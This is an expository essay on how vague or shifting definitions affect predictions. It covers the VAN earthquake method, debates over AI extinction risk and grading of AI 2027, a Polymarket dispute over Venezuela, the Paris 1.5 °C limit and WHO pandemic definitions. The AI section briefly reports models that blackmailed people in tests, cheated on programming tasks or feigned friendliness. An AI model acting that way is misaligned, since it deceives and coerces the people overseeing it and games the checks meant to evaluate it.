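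In another of the letters, Robert Geller and four colleagues complained that VAN kept changing the interval between signal and earthquake. In 1981 it was a few minutes for one type of signal and about seven hours for another. By 1984 it was 6 to 115 hours, and later a month or two. VAN almost never stated when its announcements expired or how far off the magnitude and place could be. Geller and his colleagues called this "a game they can't lose", because a small earthquake that roughly fitted the prediction would usually occur within days, and VAN still left the alarm open and, if a large one followed, claimed that one instead.

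We can estimate how much each limit matters. Another critic, the engineer Stavros Anagnostopoulos, wrote that Greece has an earthquake of magnitude 5 about every 20 days on average. If these earthquakes were independent and evenly spread, which they are not, someone who predicted one at random would succeed this often:

| Prediction of a magnitude 5 earthquake | Chance of success by luck |
|---|---|
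| Anywhere in Greece, within 60 days | 95% |
| Anywhere in Greece, within 30 days | 78% |
| Anywhere in Greece, within 7 days | 30% |
| Within one thirtieth of the area, within 30 days | 5% |

VAN gave its limits as about 100 km for location, 0.7 units for magnitude and up to several weeks for time. A circle with a radius of 100 km covers about a thirtieth of the region, so on these figures VAN's predictions were much closer to the last row than to the first. The magnitude limit was looser than it sounds, because a prediction of magnitude 6 would cover anything from 5.3 to 6.7, and an earthquake at the top of that range releases about 125 times as much energy as one at the bottom.

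In *VAN earthquake predictions*, Kagan (1996) tested 28 of the VAN group's predictions from 1987 to 1989. He counted an earthquake as a success if it occurred within 100 km of the predicted place, within 0.7 units of the predicted magnitude, and within 11 or 22 days, depending on the type of signal. Seven earthquakes qualified. To estimate how many would qualify by chance, he shuffled the earthquakes' dates a million times but kept their places and magnitudes the same. An average of 3.3 earthquakes qualified per shuffle, and seven or more qualified in only 3.6 percent of shuffles, which would be a success for VAN by the usual 5 percent standard.

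Kagan gave two reasons for doubting VAN's result. First, VAN had adjusted its rules, which contained at least six adjustable numbers, after seeing the earthquakes used to score them. Second, earthquakes come in clusters, so anyone who raises an alarm after one strong earthquake has a good chance of catching another. Kagan tried this without electrical measurements and also scored seven successes, although he too had experimented with the settings of his rule. When he used a different earthquake catalogue, VAN had six successes, and the chance of doing that well by luck rose to 10 or 12 percent.

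He had to leave out one prediction because its wording was too vague to determine whether it had come true. VAN had given it a time limit "of the order of" one month, and the only earthquake that might have fulfilled it came more than 32 days later.

VAN's members denied that they had changed their criteria after the fact. Varotsos, Lazaridou and Hadjicontis (1996), in *Reply to “Earthquake prediction evaluation standards applied to the VAN Method”*, answered another critic that they had published their limits before 1987 for all but three of 29 predictions, and had set the time limit for those three in 1988. They also had a good answer to the complaint about small earthquakes. Under the critics' rule, a minor tremor would cancel the alarm, so VAN would get no credit if the magnitude 7 earthquake it had predicted struck the next day.

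Some independent tests favoured the group. Aceves, Park and Strauss (1996), in *Statistical evaluation of the VAN Method using the historic earthquake catalog*, counted 67.9 percent of VAN's predictions from these years as successful, against an average of 37.2 percent for predictions drawn at random from past earthquakes. In Kagan's test, only five of the 28 predictions, or 18 percent, had a matching earthquake. A method whose success rate can be 18 or 68 percent, depending on the rules each tester chooses, has not made definite predictions. This is a problem for VAN as well as its critics, because even if the signals were real, the group could not prove it with these records. Kagan proposed using old earthquakes to set the rules, then fixing them and testing them only on new earthquakes.

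The US Geological Survey made an earthquake prediction in 1985 that could be proved wrong. Six similar earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck the Parkfield section of California's San Andreas Fault at fairly regular intervals between 1857 and 1966. The survey expected the next by 1993 and installed instruments throughout the area. The earthquake came in 2004, so the prediction was clearly wrong about the date.

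### Earthquake forecasts for thirty years

Seismologists make forecasts that people act on, but these cover decades. Lumen Learning's *Reading*, a textbook chapter, reports an estimate that the San Francisco area had a 62 percent chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more between 2003 and 2032. The place, period and size are all clear, but the period is much too long for an evacuation. If the risk is the same every year, 62 percent over thirty years is about 3.2 percent a year, or about one chance in 11,000 on any given day.

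Suppose such an earthquake would cost the average household $100,000. A family that leaves town for one day avoids an expected loss of about $9, which is less than the cost of the petrol. Strengthening the house protects it for all thirty years. If that prevents half of the damage, it is worth 0.5 × 0.62 × $100,000, or $31,000. The forecast can therefore justify a strict building code but not an evacuation. USGS has said that it concentrates on making structures safer instead of trying to predict earthquakes in the short term.

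This useful forecast falls short of Popper's standard because a probability between 0 and 1 doesn't strictly rule out any single outcome. If no large earthquake comes by 2032, the forecast will not have been refuted, since it allowed a 38 percent chance of that. Seismologists can deal with this by checking many forecasts together. If they give a 62 percent chance to each of a hundred separate regions and only twenty have an earthquake, something is wrong with their method.

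Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts probabilities of human extinction with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who calculated in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before they were six. Anyone who doubted him could add up the same parish records. No such records exist for civilisations that built superintelligence, so we can't check a probability of extinction in the same way. We can check whether these forecasters are good at predicting other things, but that is indirect evidence, and skill at forecasting elections may not carry over.

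### The charge against AI risk

Some critics think warnings about superintelligence have the same fault as VAN's announcements. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that people who warn of extinction are taking an unscientific position. He asked what hypothesis they were testing, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know the danger was getting close.

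In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu of the AI company Mechanize criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a theory about how training shapes AI systems should also predict something about current systems, and that if it predicts only what superintelligence will do, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists.

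Barnett and his co-authors also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining everything after the fact. They say the two men foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make AI with such abilities friendly, but now maintain that their theory was compatible with both. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence because companies trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and his co-authors answer that one could say the same of a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. He might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

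The comparison with the colleague is weaker than it looks. People have long experience of colleagues offering cookies, and very few of those cookies were poisoned. They also know that colleagues have human motives, while whether AI has such motives is in dispute. If an employer had rewarded a man thousands of times for seeming generous and corrected him whenever he didn't, his cookies would be weaker evidence that he was generous. Still, the critics are right that "it might be pretending" fits any good behaviour, so it can't support the theory by itself.

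### Extinction and the evidence before it

A prediction of extinction can be falsified, even though nobody would be left to record it if it came true. "Humanity will be extinct by 2100" would be refuted if anyone were alive on New Year's Day 2100, though nobody could ever confirm it. Yudkowsky and Soares predict, without giving a date, that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. Somebody could refute this by building one that way and surviving. They want to prevent that experiment, so it would be unreasonable to demand its result before taking precautions.

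A better reply is that a disaster would have causes that researchers can look for early. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that training gives AI systems drives that nobody intended. They list six kinds of evidence, including a model that blackmailed people in tests, another that regularly cheated on programming tasks, and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They argue that their theory of "alien drives" predicts such cases, while the theory that AI is easy to make nice does not.

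Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are human failings, so the evidence fits "human drives" better than alien ones. They seem right that the list doesn't show that the drives are alien. If a model picked up human vices from human writing, we would expect the same six items. But a superintelligence with the drives of a human tyrant would still be dangerous. Their other point, that such behaviour is rare, bears more directly on the risk.

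Misbehaviour can support a theory only if good behaviour would have counted against it. Suppose someone gives a 50 percent chance to the theory that training produces unintended drives. She thinks serious misbehaviour is 90 percent likely if the theory is true and 60 percent likely if it is false. If she sees misbehaviour, her confidence in the theory rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60 percent. If she sees none, it falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably discount polite conversation, which is likely whether or not their theory is true. But if cheating on programming tasks supports their theory, then it would have to count against the theory if models stopped cheating even where nobody could catch them.

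The two sides also disagree about whether early evidence applies later. Yudkowsky and Soares say engineers can test their ideas only before an AI is able to kill everyone, and the ideas must then work the first time once it can. Barnett and his co-authors see no sharp line between these two periods. They point to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world either, and they expect AI systems to spend a long time in this middle range, where people can find and correct faults. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a story about enslaved dragons that will roast their masters once grown, however slowly they grow.

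This is a disagreement about how AI will behave. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the premises of each argument in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, and found the same pattern. On extinction, guests disagreed mostly about forecasts and about what causes what, and seldom about present facts. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree on the current state of the technology but not on how fast its abilities will grow or whether people could recover from a failure. The guests left about 40 percent of their definitions unstated, so some disagreement about words may have gone unnoticed.

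### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is the clearest example of a warning about AI with predictions that could turn out to be wrong. In February 2026 its authors compared the story's first year with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that progress on the quantitative predictions ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and that most of the other predictions were on schedule.

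| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Even predictions with numbers left the authors some choices. They averaged the results by category, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the average. A plain average of the 15 would have given 75 percent. Their published graph of how long a programming task AI could complete contained an error. Progress was at 66 percent of the pace shown on the graph and 104 percent of the pace their model actually implied.

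One sentence in the story predicted that 2025 would have no incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a Google chatbot telling a user to die. A footnote excluded anything that users had deliberately provoked. The "MechaHitler" incident was a borderline case, because users had partly provoked it and Grok had partly produced it on its own. The story's authors called it a potential counterexample but didn't settle whether it counted.

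They graded the story again in the summer of 2026. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) puts the pace at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the prediction. Part of the increase may come from the method, since they dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores. Their worst error concerned how much the public cares about AI, as measured by a particular survey. AI did seem to matter more to people than a year earlier, so they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. VAN's critics would recognise the temptation to change the measure afterwards, but the forecasters still reported the miss. They also admitted that the story had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently had not happened.

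The grades run from 58 to 90 percent, depending on the date and the method. All of them support the rough conclusion that AI was progressing more slowly than the story predicted, but not several times more slowly. Someone who had planned for the story's dates could push them back by a year or two without deciding which average was correct.

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote a story describing each year up to 2026. An outsider graded it in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) and judged 7 of 9 predictions for 2022 entirely correct, 5 of 10 for 2023, and 7 of 16 for 2024. As one would expect, the details were less accurate for later years.

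These grades measure how fast AI is improving and are little help in judging whether it will be dangerous. The authors named several results to watch for by the end of 2026, when *AI 2027* has AI nearly doubling the speed of software research and the leading company earning $55 billion a year. If the real figures are much lower, that will count against their dates but not against their view that a superintelligence would probably have the wrong goals. A reader of the *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* post on LessWrong complained that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned, meaning it has the goals its makers intended, until something goes badly wrong.

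Faster progress would not convince the critics either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that Lifland and Mechanize differ crucially on how much they think test scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI, so both could see the same score and keep their opinions. Andreessen's question about what would falsify the warning therefore has a fairly good answer for the speed of AI progress but a poor one for the danger. Proponents could improve the answer about danger by writing down, before the next models appear, how often they expect those models to cheat, deceive or resist correction, and what rate would make them less worried.

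### The bet on an invasion of Venezuela

On 3 January 2026, American special forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and flew him out of the country. People who had bet on Polymarket, an online prediction market, that the United States would invade Venezuela expected to be paid. Polymarket refused to pay them. Quartz reported that the contract required a military offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela", and the company ruled that capturing one man did not qualify. President Trump had said that the United States would "run" the country, but Polymarket decided that this was not enough either.

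Traders had put more than $10.5 million into these bets. Boing Boing's *Polymarket refuses to pay $10.5 million in Venezuela “invasion” bets* quotes one who thought it "plainly absurd" that sending in troops and kidnapping a head of state did not count as an invasion. Polymarket had written a definition, as careful forecasters are supposed to, but it was narrower than the ordinary meaning of "invasion" and depended on what the American government intended. Someone who had watched every soldier's movements would still have had to decide what the raid was for, and how much influence over a country amounts to control.

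Polymarket had less trouble with a different question about the same raid. According to Michigan Public's *A $400,000 profit on Maduro's capture raises insider trading questions on Polymarket* (2026), one user bet about $32,000 that Maduro would lose power by the end of January and made more than $400,000. It is usually much easier to determine whether a president is still in office than whether a raid is an invasion.

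The raid killed 75 people. Whatever Polymarket decided, a Caracas hospital that had stocked up on blood because it feared an invasion would have needed the blood, and an airline that had stopped flying over the city would have been right to do so.

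## Climate change: acting on "dangerous" and "1.5 °C"

In the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, governments agreed to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that would prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but they did not define "dangerous". The negotiators of this treaty, which is the basis for all later climate negotiations, named ecosystems, food production and economic development as things to protect. They set no temperature limit, as the environmental research organisation WRI notes.

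"Dangerous" is vague, and it is also contested in Gallie's sense. Warming that floods a low-lying island may do little harm to an inland country, and climate research can't determine whose losses should set the standard.

Governments made commitments without defining "dangerous". In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrial countries agreed to cut their emissions to about 5 percent below 1990 levels, on average, by 2008–2012. The United States never ratified the protocol, but its Senate had objected to the cost and the exemption of developing countries, not to the lack of a definition.

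The temperature limit came later. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, first related overall damage to levels of average warming in 2001, according to *How well can we quantify when 1.5°C of global warming has been exceeded?* (Thorne, Nicklas and colleagues, 2026). Governments could then consider which risks were unacceptable. The European Council and the G8 settled on 2 °C above pre-industrial levels, and the Cancún Agreements of 2010 made this a global goal. Experts then concluded that even 2 °C carried severe risks, and small island states and the least developed countries pushed for 1.5 °C. Governments compromised in the Paris Agreement of 2015, promising to hold warming "well below 2°C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C.

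Replacing "dangerous" with a temperature resembles Carnap's explication, except that the number was negotiated. *Understanding the 1.5°C global warming level* (2026), from the British Parliament's research service, POST, warns that 1.5 °C is not a precise boundary between safe and dangerous climates, because the risks rise with every increment of warming. Scientists' estimates of those risks have also risen, while the limit has stayed the same. The level of risk from extreme weather that the IPCC associated with 1.5 °C in its 2013–14 assessment corresponded to only 1.2 °C in its next one. For coral reefs and other threatened systems, the equivalent figure fell to 1.0 °C.

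### What the Paris limit leaves undefined

Governments never agreed how to calculate the 1.5 °C figure, so even someone who knew every thermometer reading of this century in advance could not say when the world will pass it. The figure is measured from "pre-industrial" levels, but governments did not give dates for that period. The IPCC's glossary at the time dated the start of the industrial period to 1750, but good global records begin around 1850, so most scientists use the average for 1850–1900. The world had probably warmed by about 0.1 °C before then.

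Governments also did not choose which temperature dataset to use. In *1.5ºC and all that*, Gavin Schmidt (2025) compares four datasets that go back to at least 1850 and finds that they put 2024 between 1.45 and 1.65 °C above their own baselines. Most datasets combine air temperatures over land with water temperatures at sea. Climate models predict that the air above the sea warms 2 to 12 percent more than the water, but some long-term observations suggest that the water warms more.

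Scientists also disagree about whether to count all warming or only the part that people caused. Thorne and colleagues recommend publishing both figures. In a comment on *How well can we quantify when 1.5 °C of global warming has been exceeded?*, Annika Högner and two colleagues reply that the 1992 convention defines climate change as the result of human activity, so only human-caused warming should count.

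The effect of each choice is small compared with the warming itself, but large compared with the distance left to the limit:

| Choice | Effect on the figure |
|---|---|
| Which long dataset to use for 2024 | 1.45 to 1.65 °C |
| A baseline before 1850 instead of 1850–1900 | adds about 0.1 °C |
| All long-term warming to the end of 2024, or only the human-caused part | 1.40 or 1.34 °C |
| An average of the 20 years or the ten years to 2022 | 1.03 or 1.15 °C |

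Revised estimates of past warming create a further problem. Between two IPCC assessments, scientists raised their estimate of the warming up to 1986–2005 by 0.08 °C. On a literal reading of "1.5 °C", this revision put the world 0.08 °C closer to the limit without any additional warming. The distance did not change if negotiators meant a certain amount of warming beyond what they knew about in 2015.

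Thorne and colleagues suggest that governments could measure from a recent, well-observed period instead. If everyone agreed to treat 1981–2010 as exactly 0.7 °C above pre-industrial levels, the estimate of long-term warming would be 1.36 °C (range 1.32 to 1.41), compared with 1.40 °C (range 1.23 to 1.58) without that agreement. The range would be about a quarter as wide, without any new knowledge of nineteenth-century temperatures. The disadvantage is that the official figure would differ slightly from the familiar one. Governments may also have had a reason to leave the text vague, since Thorne and colleagues suspect that the ambiguity helped every government accept it.

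### Why 2024 did not count as a breach

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, reported that the average global temperature in 2024 was about 1.55 °C above the 1850–1900 level, but it did not announce a breach of the Paris Agreement's 1.5 °C level. WMO's *New report suggests more global temperature records ahead* (2026) explains that the agreement's temperature levels refer to long-term warming, which scientists typically assess over 20 years. Governments have agreed to assess the goal "over a period of decades", but have not said how many.

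One hot year barely changes a 20-year average. If nineteen years average 1.20 °C and the twentieth reaches 1.55 °C, the average for all twenty is about 1.22 °C. Some of the heat in 2024 came from El Niño, a temporary natural warming of the tropical Pacific, and human-caused warming that year was about 1.36 °C. The year was still a bad sign, since research cited by POST suggests that the first year above 1.5 °C probably falls within the first 20-year period whose average reaches that level.

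A 20-year average represents the middle of its period, so one that uses only past years is ten years out of date. Betts, Belcher and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Approaching 1.5°C* that the world passed 1.0 °C on this measure in 2011, but that nobody could have confirmed it until 2021. Human-caused warming currently adds about 0.27 °C per decade. If that continued, the underlying temperature would be nearly 1.8 °C above the baseline by the time the previous 20 years averaged 1.5 °C.

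To avoid the delay while still matching the IPCC's 20-year definition, Betts and colleagues proposed averaging the last ten years of observations with a forecast for the next ten. For 2022 this gave 1.23 to 1.31 °C, depending on the forecast. Using three assumptions about future emissions changed the result by only 0.02 °C, so the indicator depends little on guesses about climate policy. A large volcanic eruption would matter more, because it could cool the planet for several years and make the forecast wrong.

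The Met Office, Britain's weather service, publishes the indicator on its dashboard. WMO brought together about ten experts, including Betts, to find a single method. In January 2026, Thorne and colleagues reported that WMO was still considering how to put such monitoring into operation. Their own estimate combines seven methods, with a version of Betts's indicator making up about a tenth of the weight. Neither WMO nor the parties to the Paris Agreement appear to have adopted an official test.

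Climate scientists disagree about how much it matters exactly when the world passes 1.5 °C. In Scientific American's *How Will Climate Scientists Know When the World Gets to the 1.5 C Mark?*, Betts says that reaching 1.5 °C may trigger policy responses, or at least public ones, and that he wants to avoid some people saying the world has reached it while others deny it. In *How to think about a looming climate threshold*, Zeke Hausfather says that whether the world formally passes the mark in 2026, 2028 or 2030 "doesn't really matter". Both can be right, because the date matters to a government that has promised to act once the world passes 1.5 °C, but not to one deciding whether to close a coal plant this year.

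The methods also agree fairly closely. *The kinematics of global warming* (2026) applies four of them to several datasets and gets averages between 1.36 and 1.45 °C.

### "Well below 2 °C"

The Paris Agreement's other limit, "well below 2 °C", has no official definition either. *Future-proofing interpretations of the Paris Agreement's limit of well below 2 °C* (Lamboll and Rogelj, 2026) found that policy documents usually treat it as a probability of staying below 2 °C, somewhere between 66 and 90 percent. Dutch courts and the European Parliament have cited figures based on such readings.

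Each probability of staying below 2 °C implies a different *median* peak warming, the level that the world is as likely to exceed as not. On the science available in 2015, a 66 percent chance meant a median of about 1.83 °C, and an 83 percent chance meant 1.63 °C. A 90 percent chance meant 1.54 °C, so aiming for it is hardly different from aiming for 1.5 °C.

Lamboll and Rogelj object that a goal of this kind gets weaker as forecasts improve. Suppose the errors in a forecast of peak warming follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.36 °C. To have a 90 percent chance of staying below 2 °C, planners must aim for 2 − 1.28 × 0.36, or 1.54 °C. If better information later reduces the standard deviation to 0.1 °C, they can aim for 1.87 °C with the same 90 percent chance. Nobody would ordinarily call that "well below" 2 °C. This happens because the goal is defined by a probability, so the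 warming planners can aim for depends on how uncertain the forecast is.

They propose converting the old readings into median temperatures, using the science of 2015, and then holding those temperatures fixed. They exclude the 66 percent reading because people already used it for the weaker wording of the Cancún Agreements, "below 2 °C". The remaining readings give a limit between 1.65 and 1.8 °C. The proposal comes from two researchers and has no legal force, but it narrows the dispute to a range that warming at the current rate would cross in five or six years.

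### Words for probability

The IPCC had more success in defining its words for probability. Its authors use a fixed scale, which includes these terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Thorne and colleagues used this scale to report that long-term warming was "unlikely" to have passed 1.5 °C by the end of 2024, and that human-caused warming was "very unlikely" to have done so. If the errors follow a bell curve, the reported uncertainty ranges imply chances of about 13 and 2.5 percent, respectively. The scale clarifies the probability (p) in the risk triplet but not the scenario (s), so a reader still has to know which kind of warming each statement refers to.

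Publishing an expert definition doesn't ensure that readers will use it. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked people in 24 countries what probabilities they thought sentences from IPCC reports conveyed. Their answers were closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. People understood the sentences better when the numerical range appeared next to the word. WMO now prints the figures too. Without them, readers couldn't distinguish a 75 percent chance from an 86 percent chance, because WMO calls both "likely", while it calls a 91 percent chance "very likely".

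A person who misreads "very unlikely" as meaning 30 percent may pay for protection that isn't worth its price.

### The dispute over "tipping points"

Some climate scientists have criticized the popular term "tipping points" as too vague. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, argue that it oversimplifies very different processes in nature and society. They also think it conveys urgency without giving people a useful basis for action, partly because nobody knows where most of the thresholds are. They recommend describing each process more specifically.

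Published definitions support part of this complaint. WRI describes tipping points as thresholds beyond which parts of the Earth may undergo "abrupt, self-perpetuating and potentially irreversible changes". The IPCC's glossary describes a threshold beyond which a system reorganises, "often abruptly and/or irreversibly". Abruptness and irreversibility don't always occur together. The Greenland ice sheet could pass a point after which it keeps shrinking, but it would take many centuries to melt. Arctic summer sea ice can disappear much faster, but it would probably return if the planet cooled. Calling both of them tipping points can easily give people the impression that the Greenland ice will vanish suddenly, or that the sea ice will never come back.

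Kopp and colleagues also object that people confuse these physical thresholds, such as an ice sheet's, with policy limits that governments chose, such as 1.5 °C. Someone who thinks 1.5 °C is itself a tipping point may conclude, once the world has passed it, that further emissions cuts are useless.

Defenders of the term "tipping point" reasonably answer that some damage does behave this way. A city planner who assumes that the sea will rise smoothly with temperature could badly underestimate the risk if part of an ice sheet starts to collapse. Every tenth of a degree matters, but one particular tenth could matter far more than the others. More specific language would also meet this need, since a planner learns more from a warning that a stretch of ice may retreat irreversibly above a certain range of temperatures than from the words "tipping point". Both sides accept that climate change is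 dangerous and that emissions should fall. Kopp and colleagues want to replace a vague word in the warning, but they don't suggest waiting for the replacement before acting.

### Cutting emissions and declaring a breach

The case for cutting emissions holds despite these gaps in definition. The world is warming by every definition of warming, and each tonne of carbon dioxide adds to it. If damage rises with temperature, a cut prevents some damage whether the right limit is 1.5, 1.65 or 1.8 °C, and it is worth making if it costs less than the damage it prevents.

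Deciding how large the cuts should be is harder. An expensive programme might be necessary to stay below 1.65 °C but not to stay below 1.8 °C. Economists can compare its cost with the damage expected at each temperature without defining "dangerous", much as an engineer would use a risk curve. But they have to decide how much weight to give the drowned island, the question governments avoided in 1992.

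The gaps do obstruct anyone who has to decide whether the world has passed a limit, or how close it is. WRI puts the remaining *carbon budget* for 1.5 °C, the carbon dioxide that people can still emit without exceeding that limit, at 130 billion tonnes, or about three years of current emissions. By the IPCC's best estimate, every 1,000 billion tonnes adds about 0.45 °C, so 0.1 °C corresponds to roughly 220 billion tonnes. Moving the baseline from 1850–1900 to 1750 would therefore use up more than the whole budget. A company that has promised to stay within its share can't tell whether it has any left until someone sets the baseline. A court enforcing that promise has the same difficulty, which is separate from the question in American litigation of whether greenhouse gases endanger the public.

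Governments could manage without a definition of "dangerous" partly because they could measure what they were trying to control. Scientists have recorded carbon dioxide continuously at Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958, and its concentration there rose from about 356 parts per million in 1992 to about 425 in 2024. They also had more than a century of thermometer readings when the convention was signed. People who warn about superintelligence have no comparable record. The disputes over 1.5 °C concern tenths of a degree on a scale that all sides accept.

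## Pandemics: acting on disputed definitions

Health officials have no agreed scale for pandemics comparable to the degrees that climate negotiators use. Textbooks generally define a pandemic as an epidemic that has crossed national borders and spread around the world or over a very large area, usually making many people ill. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* criticizes phrases such as "very large area" as vague. *The effect of the definition of ‘pandemic’ on quantitative assessments* draws attention to the mention of borders. An outbreak that travels 500 kilometres in central Europe may cross several borders, while one that travels 2,000 kilometres in Australia crosses none.

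### The 2009 influenza pandemic

In April 2009 doctors identified a new strain of H1N1 influenza in North America. At the time, a World Health Organization (WHO) web page described an influenza pandemic as a new virus causing epidemics worldwide "with enormous numbers of deaths and illness". *The elusive definition of pandemic influenza* (Doshi, 2011) recounts that WHO removed this phrase on 4 May, after a question from a CNN reporter. WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June.

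Most people who caught the virus had a mild illness, and governments had spent heavily on their response. In 2010 the Council of Europe cited the edited page as evidence that WHO had changed its definition so it could declare a pandemic without showing the disease was severe. WHO replied in *The international response to the influenza pandemic* (2010) that the virus had reached virtually every country and differed from seasonal influenza in ways that met the criteria for a pandemic. It maintained that the deleted words were a description and had never been part of the formal definition. WHO also said in a press release that the words had been on the website "for some months", but Doshi found they had been there for over six years.

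Doshi thought both sides were partly right. WHO had never had a formal definition of pandemic influenza, so it could not have changed one. Its guidelines defined six phases of alert, and it declared phase 6 because the virus was causing community outbreaks in at least two WHO regions. *Facts About the Definition of the Pandemic Influenza (H1N1) 2009*, from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, presents similar criteria as the definition of a pandemic and confirms that severity is not among them.

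The critics had a better case about another change. WHO's 2005 guidelines required a new *subtype*, meaning a virus with a different combination of surface proteins. The guidelines of April 2009 required only a new *reassortant*, a virus with a new mixture of genes. The 2009 virus was an H1N1 virus, a subtype that had already been infecting people for decades, so, as Doshi notes, it would not have qualified under the older wording. Despite this change, WHO defended its criteria as "hard to bend".

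WHO appointed a committee led by Harvey Fineberg, an American health policy expert, to review its response. According to Doshi, the committee's draft report found no evidence of malfeasance but criticized WHO's "reluctance to acknowledge its part in allowing misunderstanding". WHO presented the final report to its member states in May 2011, in *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)*.

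### What the declaration triggered

Many governments had plans that moved to a new stage when WHO raised its phase, and several European governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect at phase 6. Such a contract must depend on an event both sides can recognise. The phase 6 criteria came close to passing the clarity test, because anyone who knew where the virus was spreading could tell whether it had caused community outbreaks in two regions.

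However, the criteria described the scenario s of the risk triplet exactly but left out the damage x, which a government needs to know when deciding how much vaccine to buy. In a hypothetical country of 60 million, a virus infects 12 million people, and a £1 billion vaccination programme would prevent half of the deaths. If the virus kills one in 5,000 of those infected, the programme saves 1,200 lives at about £830,000 each. If it kills one in 50, the programme saves 120,000 lives at about £8,300 each. WHO would declare phase 6 in both cases.

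The old description also encouraged people to confuse two meanings of "pandemic". A WHO document from 2005 stated that in an influenza pandemic "large numbers of deaths will occur". When WHO then announced a pandemic, the public could easily conclude that large numbers of people were about to die, although the earlier statement was about a severe disease and the announcement was about a widespread one. WHO's numbered phases probably made this worse. Unlike hurricane categories, which rise with the strength of the wind, the phases rose with the spread of the virus, so a mild disease could reach the top of the scale. Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, told the review committee that the phases were meant to raise preparedness without undue alarm and had done the opposite.

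WHO left severity out of its definition of a pandemic because nobody knows early in an outbreak how many infections are fatal. This is partly because doctors see the sickest patients first. Manufacturers need months to make a vaccine, so if WHO had waited for reliable death rates, the vaccine would have come too late for many people. WHO considered adding a severity index before declaring phase 6 but decided it was too complex. The review committee thought WHO could keep a definition based on spread and measure severity separately.

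Measuring severity requires definitions too. *Revision of clinical case definitions* explains that before 2009 no global standard defined which patients had a "severe acute respiratory infection", which greatly hampered efforts to monitor the pandemic's severity. A country that counts only patients in intensive care will report fewer severe cases than one that counts everybody in hospital, even if the virus is equally dangerous in both. A government could avoid some of the difficulty by ordering vaccine when the virus spreads and keeping the right to cancel later deliveries once it knows the death rate.

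Doshi wanted officials to match their response to the threat instead of sorting influenza into "pandemic" and "seasonal". He argued that the severity of epidemics lies on a spectrum. He also thought the definition would probably stop mattering if a widespread and severe disease appeared, because few people would need convincing that it called for urgent action. The dispute over the 2009 virus lasted so long because the virus had clearly spread widely enough to be a pandemic but was mild for one.

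### "Airborne" and COVID-19

Infection-control specialists traditionally divided the particles people breathe and cough out into *droplets* and *aerosols*. Droplets were larger than five micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) and supposedly fell to the ground within a metre or two. Aerosols were smaller and could float across a room. Specialists called a disease "airborne" if it spread over longer distances by aerosols, as measles does.

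The traditional cutoff at five micrometres has no physical basis. In still air, particles this small fall at a speed proportional to the square of their diameter. Ignoring evaporation, a droplet 50 micrometres wide takes about 20 seconds to fall 1.5 metres, one 6 micrometres wide takes about 23 minutes, and one 5 micrometres wide takes about 33 minutes. Yet the rule put the 6-micrometre droplet in the same category as the 50-micrometre one.

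The two categories led to different precautions. Hospital staff wore surgical masks near patients to guard against droplets, and people elsewhere kept their distance and washed their hands. An airborne disease required close-fitting respirators for staff and specially ventilated rooms for patients.

In early 2020, WHO and other experts said that the COVID-19 virus spread by droplets, as Medical Xpress' *WHO clarifies terminology for air-transmitted pathogens* (2024) reports. That March, WHO announced on social media that the disease was not airborne. It advised health workers to use respirators mainly for procedures that specialists thought produced aerosols, such as inserting a tube into the windpipe. In July 2020, 239 scientists supported an open letter asking health authorities to recognise spread through the air and recommend better ventilation. According to CIDRAP's *Global health groups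 propose new terminology for pathogens*, WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were reluctant to use the word "airborne" until well into the pandemic.

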